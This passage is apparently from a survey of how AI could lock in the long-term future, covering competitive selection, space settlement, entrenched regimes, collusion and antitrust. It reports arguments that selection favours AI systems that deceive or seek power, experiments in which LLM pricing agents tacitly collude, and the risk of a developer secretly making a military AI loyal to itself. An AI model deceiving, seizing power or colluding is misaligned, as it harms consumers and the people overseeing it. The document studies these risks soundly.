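Assadi's historical case is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years nearly all the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", and Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

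Ancient DNA supports part of this account, since migrants from Anatolia replaced much of the earlier population in many parts of Europe. But David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people experimented with farming, and sometimes gave it up, for thousands of years. Some communities therefore did choose whether to farm. Assadi's argument still holds if those that chose foraging later lost their land to neighbours that farmed. The industrial revolution later transformed farming societies, so the case also shows that competition can steer history for millennia without fixing it permanently.

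### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks applied the three conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to hand more work to AI systems and supervise them less. A freight company whose managers approve every route may lose customers to one whose AI decides in seconds, even if the managers sometimes catch mistakes. Hendrycks thinks this process will favour systems that deceive people or seek power when that helps them spread. He proposes designing their motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

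One objection is that people do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that are mostly safe around children, and customers may likewise reject AI systems that lie to them. But customers can only do this if they can detect the lies. Breeders also choose partly to suit themselves, while a company that picks a safer but slower system may go out of business.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom worried that competition could eliminate consciousness. He imagined uploaded minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until they are no longer conscious. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, art and friendship. He suggested that people evolved some of these activities partly to show off their abilities. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, would no longer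 need these activities.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a similar process in institutions, which could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Like Drago and Laine in *The Intelligence Curse*, they expect states and companies to neglect people whose work they no longer need. They add that culture could also drift away from human wishes, and that each of these changes could speed up the others. For instance, companies that earn most of their income from AI could pay for lobbying, and the resulting laws could speed up automation.

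One reply is that people would still own property and vote, and faithful AI advisers could warn them in time to use both. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each AI system loyal to its user would be enough, because any firm or country that held back alone would still lose ground. Ownership may not protect most people either. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that if AI replaced labour, wealth would concentrate among people who start rich and save the most. If two groups start with equal wealth and earn a 10 percent annual return, and one saves 90 percent of its income while the other saves half, the first owns about 98 percent of their combined wealth after a century, so this process would select for saving. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing capital worldwide, which would require countries to cooperate.

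### Settling space

Competition might be hardest to restrain at the edge of an expanding civilisation. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who settle around one star, build new ships and send them on to others. If nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the front. Hanson used this result to predict where they would settle, how long they would stay and how many ships they would launch, while assuming little about their technology or wishes. In *The Great Filter*, he notes that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to reproduce end up outnumbered.

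A small difference in speed would be enough. If one group travels at 50 percent of the speed of light and another at 51 percent, the faster one reaches a star 10,000 light years away about 390 years earlier. It would also be first to every other star at that distance, and it might use up most of the resources it found there to launch its next ships.

The result depends on how many times colonists stop. Anders Sandberg points out in *Space races* that settling in short hops takes many generations, which gives selection time to work, while settling over long distances takes only a few. Suppose a trait makes a lineage 0.1 percent more numerous in each generation. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, and the lineage grows about 22,000-fold relative to its rivals. In hops of 10,000 light years, the crossing takes ten generations and the lineage gains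 only 1 percent.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that the mix of attitudes among colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If they agreed on the rules before the first ships left, slower settlers might keep their share, but enforcing the rules on ships already years away would be far harder.

### How the outcome becomes permanent

Assadi describes two ways competition could fix the future. In one, technology stops changing. Now, a practice that helps at one level of technology may be useless at the next. Suppose the 1-point advantage in the earlier example were reassigned at random between the two types every 50 years. Gains and losses would mostly cancel, and a swing from 1 to 99 percent would typically take around 17,000 years instead of 920. If discovery slowed down, the same traits would stay useful and their advantage would build up. Once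 they had spread everywhere, no new invention would make other traits more useful.

The other way is for competition to change what the survivors want. If everyone in the example agreed to stop competing in year 600, the faster type would already make up 80 percent of the population and have the most say in what happened next. Assadi imagines digital workers that people copy and edit to suit particular jobs. Over many generations, the workers might become more focused, enjoy work more, or grow more afraid of doing badly. A later treaty to protect everyone's values would protect the values that competition had produced.

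Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* treats such a Darwinian future as one of several possibilities, and favours the view that many different values could last. It also lists four developments that might together stabilise values even without much deliberate effort: technology matures, people stop dying of old age, AI systems follow any goal cheaply and reliably, and AI systems are equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. The last of these would remove most of the competition between values.

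### Three ways out

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid without at least one of three conditions. One is a world government, which could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. It would have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could resume for most of the billion or so years in which the Earth might still support life. Another condition is strong defence, because groups that rivals could not conquer would be free to live inefficiently.

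The remaining way out is coordination among independent powers. Assadi takes a small-scale example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Governments also coordinated worldwide to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

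Rivals who expect cheating will find it harder to reach agreement. The Underhanded C Contest of 2015 asked programmers to hide a cheat in software that would check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program looked harmless but would have passed an object with very little fissile material, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Agreement would be easier if people's aims became more alike. Assadi thinks this could happen if many moral disputes turn out to be disagreements about facts, or if greater wealth makes each extra gain less worth fighting for.

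He turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

He gives no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 70, 70 and 60 percent. The bound is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI systems first, the bound falls to about 26 percent. To get the product of the three probabilities below 1 percent, someone would need to be about 79 percent sure of each way out, or 99 percent sure of one of them.

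The product is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to steer the future. But the bound holds only if competition is certain to decide the outcome when all three conditions are missing. If that were only 60 percent likely, the bound would fall from 29 percent to about 18 percent. Two arguments bear on this probability. The first is that agents with almost any values can compete equally well, and the second is that inefficient ways of life can survive when competition is mild.

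### Patience and strategy-stealing

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano described the idea that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. The name comes from an argument in game theory that, in games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could copy it.

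Suppose two groups each own half the world's wealth and earn 5 percent a year on it. One wants gardens and the other wants monuments. If the first group spends 1 percent of its wealth on gardens every year while the second saves everything, the first group's share falls to about 27 percent after a century. If the first group also saves everything, it keeps half and can plant its gardens later. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument, in which groups compete hard until they are safe and only then pursue what they value.

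Wei Dai replied that people make mistakes a good strategist would not, and that an AI that deferred to those mistakes would fall behind one that didn't. People may also care less about the distant future than a patient AI would. Christiano thought this would give such an AI only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could lead to the loss of much of the future's value, and Christiano agreed that people might carelessly hand their resources to an AI with other aims. Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a research goal, since nobody has shown that it holds by default.

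There are other exceptions. Developers may find it easier to train AI systems for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, and allies may find it easier to unite around simple goals. A group that cares about human beings has to keep them fed and safe, while its rivals may not have to. If a conflict can destroy wealth as well as transfer it, a reckless group can extort a careful one by threatening to ruin them both.

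The hardest case is a competitor that wants expansion for its own sake. Suppose two groups race to claim a region with 100 units of resources, and each burns 15 to arrive sooner. If both want the resources, they would do better to agree to go slowly and split all 100. But a group that values only speed would lose by that agreement, and it would burn resources that the other wanted to keep. Patience doesn't help against such a rival, so the other group would have to outrun it, contain it or prevent anyone from creating it. How much this matters depends on whether burning resources gives a significant head start in space, which nobody knows.

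### Slack

Competitors can keep inefficient values when they have slack, meaning more resources than they need to survive. The writer Scott Alexander listed surplus resources in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) among the things that keep competition from destroying everything else people value. Rich countries today pay for pensions, museums and wildlife reserves without neighbours overrunning them. Assadi adds that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive.

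He doubts that this slack will last. A fixed stock of resources can probably support only so much wealth, so economic growth must eventually stop, while populations may keep growing. If total income stopped growing when income per person was 20 times what people needed to survive, population growth of 1 percent a year would eliminate the surplus in about 300 years. Digital minds that doubled in number every year would eliminate it in a little over four years.

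Birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, so the slower version looks unlikely for now. Selection could reverse the trend, because groups that keep having large families make up a growing share of each generation. If the Amish kept growing 3 percentage points faster than the rest of the United States, they would outnumber other Americans in a little over two centuries. This assumes they would keep their children in the faith even as they ran out of farmland, which they may not manage.

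### Hanson's objection to limiting competition

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) recommends keeping many values alive while people reflect on them, perhaps for centuries, before settling other stars or taking any other irreversible step. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Some institutions would then have to last in order to prevent a worse kind of permanence, a problem he calls the lock-in paradox.

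In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that MacAskill confuses two processes: an immortal power with fixed values taking over the world, and decentralised competition in a stable universe making the fittest values the most common. Hanson accepts that competition may produce convergence in the long run. But he guesses that convergence would come much faster if people gave a central body the power to regulate competition, because a body that strong could impose its own values. He also expects little from a long period of reflection, because he doubts that debate among experts has done much to change values in the past.

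The comparison between competition and a regulator depends on timing, for which Hanson gives no figures. If competition took 10,000 years to fix the world's values, a regulator with a 1 in 14,000 chance each year of becoming a permanent ruler would have an even chance of doing so before then. A regulator with a higher annual risk would probably lock in the future sooner than the competition it was meant to restrain.

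Some limits don't need such a powerful body. Governments phased out CFCs without creating a body that could rule them, because the factories that make CFCs are few and easy to find. Enforcing a limit on copying digital minds would be much more intrusive, because inspectors would have to examine computers in every country. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against controls on population and on the values of AI systems, which are also the controls that would do most to stop an evolutionary future.

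### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently destroys much of what the future could have been worth. Assadi points out that such a future could contain a lot of good and still fall far short of the best one available. What spreads overlaps only partly with what is good. Competition produced much of today's world, which still holds many good things.

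Some valuable traits would probably survive competition because they are useful. Competitors need intelligence and knowledge, and they often gain from keeping promises. Leisure and care for the weak look more vulnerable. Consciousness might survive if any sufficiently capable mind must have it, but it might vanish if an unconscious mind could do the same work with less energy. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, copied minds work long hours for little more than subsistence, yet he thinks most would find their lives worth living, partly because employers would copy people who enjoy work.

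Egg farming shows how competition can cause suffering that few people want. Small cages made eggs cheaper, so a farmer who gave hens more room risked losing sales to others. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, and the ban applied to all its farmers at once. A ruler who enjoyed cruelty could cause worse suffering, since competing farmers used small cages only to save money. Whether an unchosen future is worse than a chosen one therefore depends a great deal on who would do the choosing.

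People who live in a future that nobody chose may also be poor judges of it. Few people today would go back to foraging, but they grew up in societies that farming created, and the foragers who might have disagreed left few descendants. If digital workers came to love work above everything else, they would probably approve of the process that made them that way, even if earlier people would have objected.

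## Permanent lock-in with several powers still standing

Competition can lock in the future by spreading whatever grows fastest. The future can also be locked in because competition stops while every competitor survives. This could happen if no power can conquer another, if each government makes itself impossible to remove at home, if rulers make binding commitments to leave one another alone, or if the powers are so alike that it hardly matters which one wins.

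### When nobody can take anything

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if defence stayed much easier than attack until technology stopped improving, each power could hold its initial share of the world indefinitely. Earlier defensive advantages were temporary, since cannon eventually broke castle walls and tanks helped to end trench warfare. This kind of lock-in would require an advantage that no later invention overturns, and he thinks star systems might provide one.

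An initial division of territory doesn't last if outsiders can reach that territory. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to split newly discovered lands along a line in the Atlantic, but French, English and Dutch sailors ignored it. Distance and strong defences might keep latecomers from reaching territory claimed in space.

The stars might be divided up soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that launching small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it, the powers that are strongest at the time would gain the most. An auction would favour the richest. *If stars were given out today* calculates what people would get if stars were divided in proportion to wealth at the end of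 2024. Each star in the Milky Way would cost about $4,500, and Elon Musk would own roughly 100 million of them.

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects to a published scenario in which people receive claims to space resources and may sell them, which would turn pre-AGI wealth into permanent ownership of galaxies. Russia distributed sellable shares in state companies in the 1990s, but many people sold theirs cheaply and a few owners gained control. The essay suggests banning sales, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leaving each more distant shell to a future contest or civic process. A reader replied that people could capture the later rounds by copying themselves.

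Several powers might never get to share the Sun's energy. *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future* (2025) considers solar collectors in space that supply the energy to make more collectors. If one country spent $500 million starting this process and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend about $40 billion to catch up. One reader doubted that any country with the necessary technology would allow such a head start.

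Beyond the solar system, having many separate powers may be hard to avoid. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government here could rule settlements for long beyond the nearest few stars. But each settlement could be a permanent tyranny, run by the AI that its founders sent. Strong defences would protect that tyranny from its neighbours, just as they would protect an unusual but happy society.

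### Tyrannies side by side

A government that used loyal AI to make its own regime permanent would also need to hold its position against other powers. Strong defence or nuclear weapons might be enough. MacAskill expects that most subjects of such a regime would sincerely support it, because they would have been designed to. The ruler would then have little need for surveillance, and open borders would make little difference, since few subjects would want to leave.

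George Orwell imagined three permanent tyrannies coexisting in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). The superstates are always at war, but none could be conquered even by the other two together, and each has the raw materials it needs. According to a forbidden book in the novel, their rulers fight mainly to use up goods that might otherwise make people comfortable and educated enough to question their rule. The war also excuses shortages and keeps people afraid. The governments forbid contact with foreigners so that citizens don't learn that foreigners live much as they do.

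Orwell had explained this fear in a 1944 letter. He wrote that Hitler could falsify history but could not declare that two and two make five, because his gunners needed correct sums to aim. A ruler whom no rival could conquer would be free of that restraint. Rivals can therefore restrain a regime only if they could defeat it.

Orwell's arrangement is vulnerable because a superstate that secretly put its resources into better weapons might win. The forbidden book's answer is that conquest would force the winner to kill or assimilate perhaps a hundred million people of another culture. Bryan Caplan comments in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6* that the superstates already contain many cultures, which makes this a poor reason for restraint. Fear of nuclear war is a more plausible reason. In the novel, the rulers stopped using atomic bombs without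 ever signing an agreement.

### Treaties that no one can leave

Rulers could also make their restraint binding. MacAskill suggests that two countries could agree to build all their police and military AIs to obey a treaty between them. Each would have to inspect the goals of the other's systems, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. Both sides might want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of war. MacAskill thinks some of these treaties would be desirable.

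Separate powers might entrench their regimes by promising to defend one another against revolution. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other states. Austrian troops put down a revolt in Naples the next year, and Russia helped Austria crush the Hungarians in 1849. The partnership broke down five years later, when Austria sided against Russia during the Crimean War. If machines had enforced the promise, Austria could not have backed out, and revolutionaries in any of the three empires would have faced all three armies indefinitely.

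Business cartels often end because members cheat or new producers enter the market. If AI enforced a treaty between states, it would stop the cheating. New entrants would be rare, since a new state needs territory that an existing one already holds. A treaty that expired after twenty years would prevent many of the same wars as a permanent one and let the next generation renegotiate, but rulers who wanted permanence would have no reason to include an end date.

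### Rivals that behave alike

Rivals may stop competing without any treaty. Economists call this tacit collusion when firms keep prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI systems would do it. In each run, two agents using OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate, and their instructions told them only to maximise long-run profit.

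The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. Instructions that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival led to lower prices, while instructions that repeated the profit goal led to profits close to a monopoly's. When the researchers replaced an agent's own notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices, so fear of retaliation was part of the cause. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for competing agents of different kinds.

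In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) asked whether copies of one model collude more than a mixture of models. Four firms competed for 200 rounds, each using a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, so each had a strong reason to undercut.

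The table gives average profits over 20 runs of each market, on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit.

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

Identical copies did not always collude, and mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Firms captured 31 percent of the possible gain across the seven mixed markets and 40 percent in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Firms did much worse in the market with one of each model, but that result was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The four GPT firms earned little because their prices drifted above the monopoly level,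 so their customers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where every firm had started. Each firm then earned less than half of the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative arrangement. Rivals can therefore get stuck in an arrangement that is bad for all of them.

These were small models with their reasoning set to a minimum, and no new firm could enter the market. There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in places with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The comparison with governments is less direct, but their equivalent of a price cut might be to welcome a neighbour's emigrants or broadcast to its people. If every government's AI advisers expected retaliation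 for such moves, the governments might all refrain without discussing it.

Powers that behave alike also provide a weaker safeguard than their number suggests. In statistics, *n* correlated observations are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two. If the choices of different governments had a correlation of 0.5, because they used the same AI models or their rulers wanted the same things, five governments would count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred as just under two.

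### Escape velocity without a world ruler

MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each secure period to arrange a longer one, may not need a single world ruler. He usually illustrates it with a world government, but he also suggests that the American founders may have started such a process, since their constitution has preserved many of their values for more than two centuries. The country had rivals throughout that time. In his example, the values become permanent only if the United States then wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into institutions that AI enforces.

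Whether the process works among rivals depends on the threat from outside. In the earlier invented example, a regime whose internal risks kept halving had an 81 percent chance of never falling. If it also faced a constant 0.25 percent risk each year of being overthrown by foreign powers, it would have only about a 7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But if strong defence or a treaty made the foreign risk shrink on the same schedule as the internal one, its chance of lasting forever would be about 66 percent.

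If five independent regimes each had about a two-thirds chance of becoming permanent, the chance that all of them did would be about 13 percent, but the chance that at least one did would be above 99 percent. Having more powers therefore makes it less likely that the whole world is locked in, but more likely that some part of it is.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes using the same process for good ends. The country leading in AI might pause development for one month, then decide it needed another. Or it might invite every country to write a constitution within a month, and they might agree on a temporary one lasting a year. One reader objected that a series of ever longer constitutions would itself be a gradual lock-in. The two uses also differ because a ruler's wish for power stays the same from one period to the next, whereas people who are deliberating may change their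 minds and stop.

### What several locked regimes would preserve

Several permanent regimes should still keep more variety than one, and having more of them makes it more likely that at least one is good. But having more regimes does not by itself raise the expected share of people who live under a good one. If each permanent regime has a 30 percent chance of being good, that share is 30 percent whether there is one regime or five of equal size.

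Trade could improve the average. MacAskill points out that a world dictatorship gives up the gains from bargaining between groups with different moral views. For instance, a society that cared greatly about animals might pay an indifferent neighbour to close its factory farms. Such bargains require only that the neighbour want something, so even a regime that could never fall might behave better because others could bargain with it.

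A free society can also influence people in a neighbouring country by example, even across a defended border. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, describes free societies as historically the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes. This is a good argument for having at least one free rival, but an example changes nothing unless people inside the regime can still act on it. If the only powers were three tyrannies like those in Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four, none would offer the others' people a better example.

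Sceptics doubt that arrangements among rivals stay unchanged for long. The countries of western Europe fought one another for centuries and now belong to a union with open borders between most of its members. It is easier to see how a single autocracy would preserve itself, through surveillance and control of the succession, than how a system of rivals would. But Europe changed partly because outside armies destroyed its worst regime and partly because a new generation of leaders wanted something else. Neither cause would operate in a system where nobody could invade and no government ever changed its aims, so the sceptics' case depends on AI failing to keep regimes' aims fixed.

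### What plurality needs besides numbers

Rival powers can prevent permanent lock-in only if they differ from one another. Ten states that bought their advisers, police and weapons from one AI company would offer less protection than three that had built their own. People, goods and news must also be able to cross borders, or nobody can learn from a better society or move to it. Finally, someone must be able to remove a bad ruler.

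Spain under Francisco Franco had all three safeguards. Nobody invaded it after he won the civil war in 1939, and he ruled until he died in 1975. But more than a million Spaniards worked in freer countries in the 1960s and early 1970s, millions of tourists visited, and the European Economic Community would not admit a dictatorship. When Franco died, his successors could see a different model in neighbouring countries and had the power to adopt it. Spain held free elections in 1977 and joined the Community in 1986. If Franco had not aged and machines had enforced his rule, Spaniards would have had no such opening, even with the same free neighbours.

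## Ways to keep power contestable, and alternatives to rivalry

Spain's free neighbours helped it to change because Spaniards still had the power to act on their example. Rivals may therefore need help to stay roughly equal in power and open to one another. Protections that don't depend on rivals might do as much to prevent lock-in.

### Making technology spread

Vitalik Buterin proposes countering leads that keep growing by making technology spread faster than it would by itself. In *Balance of Power*, a December 2025 essay, he points to rules that already do this. The European Union requires new phones to charge through a USB-C port, and Apple changed its iPhones worldwide before the rule took effect. Some governments, including California's since 1872, don't let employers enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

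Buterin also suggests taxing products according to how much of their technology the maker keeps secret, with no tax on companies that publish it. If the tax were 20 percent of profit, a company earning 100 on a closed product would pay 20. It would publish its methods if copying by competitors would cost it 10, but it would pay the tax if copying would cost it 60. The companies with the most valuable secrets would therefore be the least likely to share them.

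A large market could impose this tax alone and apply it to imports. But a foreign government might retaliate by cutting off the product. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reports that in June an American order barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic took them down for everyone. Carvalho wants other democracies to own AI systems that nobody abroad can withdraw, though one of his examples, Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

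Forced sharing also helps criminals and hostile states, because nobody can recall a published model. Buterin's answer is d/acc, a strategy of building defences before the weapons they counter. Governments could also let companies wait before publishing, but if output were growing fast, a delay long enough for defenders to prepare might also let the leader get further ahead.

His other proposal is adversarial interoperability, a term from the writer Cory Doctorow for making a product that connects to an existing one without its owner's permission. For example, someone could write an alternative app for a social network that lets users escape the network's design without losing their contacts. Legislatures and courts would have to protect the people who make such tools. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that Power Ventures, which let people manage several social networks from one site,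 had broken computer-fraud law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

Facebook defends its control partly on privacy grounds. It had let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people through one of those apps. In AI, the nearest equivalent is distillation, which lets developers who are behind learn from a closed model without its owner's consent. Protecting distillation would help weaker countries catch up, but it could also pass on dangerous skills without the original model's safeguards.

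### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, punish abuses and order a dominant company to open its products to others. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a ruling of 2 September 2026 in which an American judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered Google to connect its tools to an open industry standard and to let publishers take their data elsewhere, under six years of supervision. These requirements make it easier to leave Google.

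Merger rules can miss small companies that are important to AI. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face could tie developers of open models to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chipmakers. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have European sales above €250 million, and Hugging Face's total annual revenue is only $150 million. Hugging Face was also the outsider that disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and the purchase would make it part of a company that sells chips to AI developers.

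Carvalho argues that authorities should return to an early aim of American antitrust law, stopping private economic power from threatening democracy. They would then have to measure control of the whole economy as well as shares of each market. Someone who buys 51 percent of a $100 billion company can have it buy 51 percent of ten $10 billion companies, each of which can buy 51 percent of ten $1 billion companies. The buyer then controls companies worth $300 billion with a claim to only about 30 percent of their value. Carvalho expects AI companies to lobby hard against such a policy and thinks citizens may need help from a rival part of the elite, in which case competition law would itself depend on rivalry.

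Competition law can also obstruct safety work. Legal 500 mentions a lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Governments could exempt agreements on the pace of AI development, but companies might use the resulting meetings to fix prices, as the lysine cartel did under cover of a trade association's meetings.

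### Checks inside one government

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that free people risk both violence among armed groups that nobody governs and oppression by whoever governs them. A republic guards against both by making its parts restrain one another. One of his main examples is the United States before the Civil War, when the states shared a federal government but kept their own militias. James Madison estimated in 1788 that the country could support a federal army of at most 30,000 men, while the states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens. The same division of power protected slavery in the southern states until the war, so checks on a central government can also shelter local tyranny.

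Madison assumed in his calculation that a country's population limits the size of its army. A federal government that built robot soldiers would face no such limit, and the states would be safe only if they could build comparable forces.

Legal limits also depend on people to act on them. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted within hours to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Machines that obeyed the president might have kept the legislators out.

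Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and several branches of government could share control of its instructions. Suppose a president, a parliament and a court each hold a key, and a would-be dictator has an independent 5 percent chance of capturing each one in a decade. The chance of capturing all three is about 1 in 8,000. But if one company trained the system, and there is a 1 percent chance that it secretly made the AI loyal to itself, the total risk is at least 1 percent. Shared control therefore helps much less if nobody can inspect the AI's goals. Someone would also have to decide which orders are illegal, and a ruler could try to capture that person too.

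Term limits would matter more if leaders stopped ageing. Honduras's 1982 constitution allowed presidents a single term and barred anyone from changing that rule. The Supreme Court set the term limit aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a disputed re-election in 2017. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues studied attempts to evade term limits around the world and found that presidents usually used legal procedures, and that the attempts failed mainly when the public resisted. AI surveillance could make that resistance harder.

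Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councillors, so that a small elite could not pick them in advance. He thinks AI could supply much of the expertise these legislators lacked. But whoever controlled their AI advisers could influence all of them at once.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers checks on a government that might emerge without being planned. If the first project to build AGI moved quickly to superintelligence, its board could decide what happened to the rest of the world. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democratic governments, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. A company's chief executive could more easily become a dictator. Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, since votes based on population would favor whichever country created digital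 citizens fastest. Ten million digital citizens, doubling every month, would outnumber a billion people elsewhere within seven months. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion.

These recommendations are tentative, and they apply only if the project is likely to become a world government. Some of them make that outcome more likely, so strengthening the checks inside the project could weaken the checks outside it. A government can take over a company that grows too powerful, but fewer opponents could stop a coalition of governments that owned the whole chip supply chain.

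Forethought also wants the founding agreement to expire, as Intelsat's did. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave its American member about 61 percent of the ownership. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, allowed no member more than 40 percent of the votes. The United States probably accepted this because it wanted other countries to use the system, but a coalition with superintelligence might not need anyone else's cooperation.

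Members can also remove an expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens if members cannot agree on a replacement. If the interim rulers stay in office until a new agreement takes effect, they have a reason to make the negotiations fail.

The strongest reason to prefer rivals to internal checks is that outsiders can help a country recover after its checks have failed. Suppose that in a world of many countries, each free country has a 1 percent chance of becoming a tyranny every year, and each tyranny has a 2 percent chance of becoming free, partly through outside influence. In the long run, about two-thirds of the countries would be free at any time. If a world republic instead had only a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a tyranny each year, but nobody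 could restore it afterward, its chance of still being free would fall below two-thirds after about 400 years and to about 5 percent after 3,000.

But if AI makes every tyranny permanent, the countries in the first world would lose their freedom ten times as fast as the republic, and rivalry would no longer help any of them recover. Rivals therefore protect freedom better over long periods only if they can still overturn or change a regime that AI has secured.

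### How many people should hold power

A constitution can divide power among a few people or among billions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future, if the powerholders differed from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

One of its models assumes that a few people are strongly committed to the correct moral values, and that a few others want distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so the two minorities can acquire them for little in return. The value of the future is the committed group's share of what the two minorities own. If each group makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value with *N* powerholders is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9998^*N*), where 1 is the best possible future. The table's last column adds "destroyers",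 people who would ruin everything and could do so alone, at an illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected value | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

Adding powerholders helps at first by raising the chance that at least one is committed to good values. The benefit levels off once both minorities are present, and extra people mostly raise the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone, since others would probably see the danger and prevent it.

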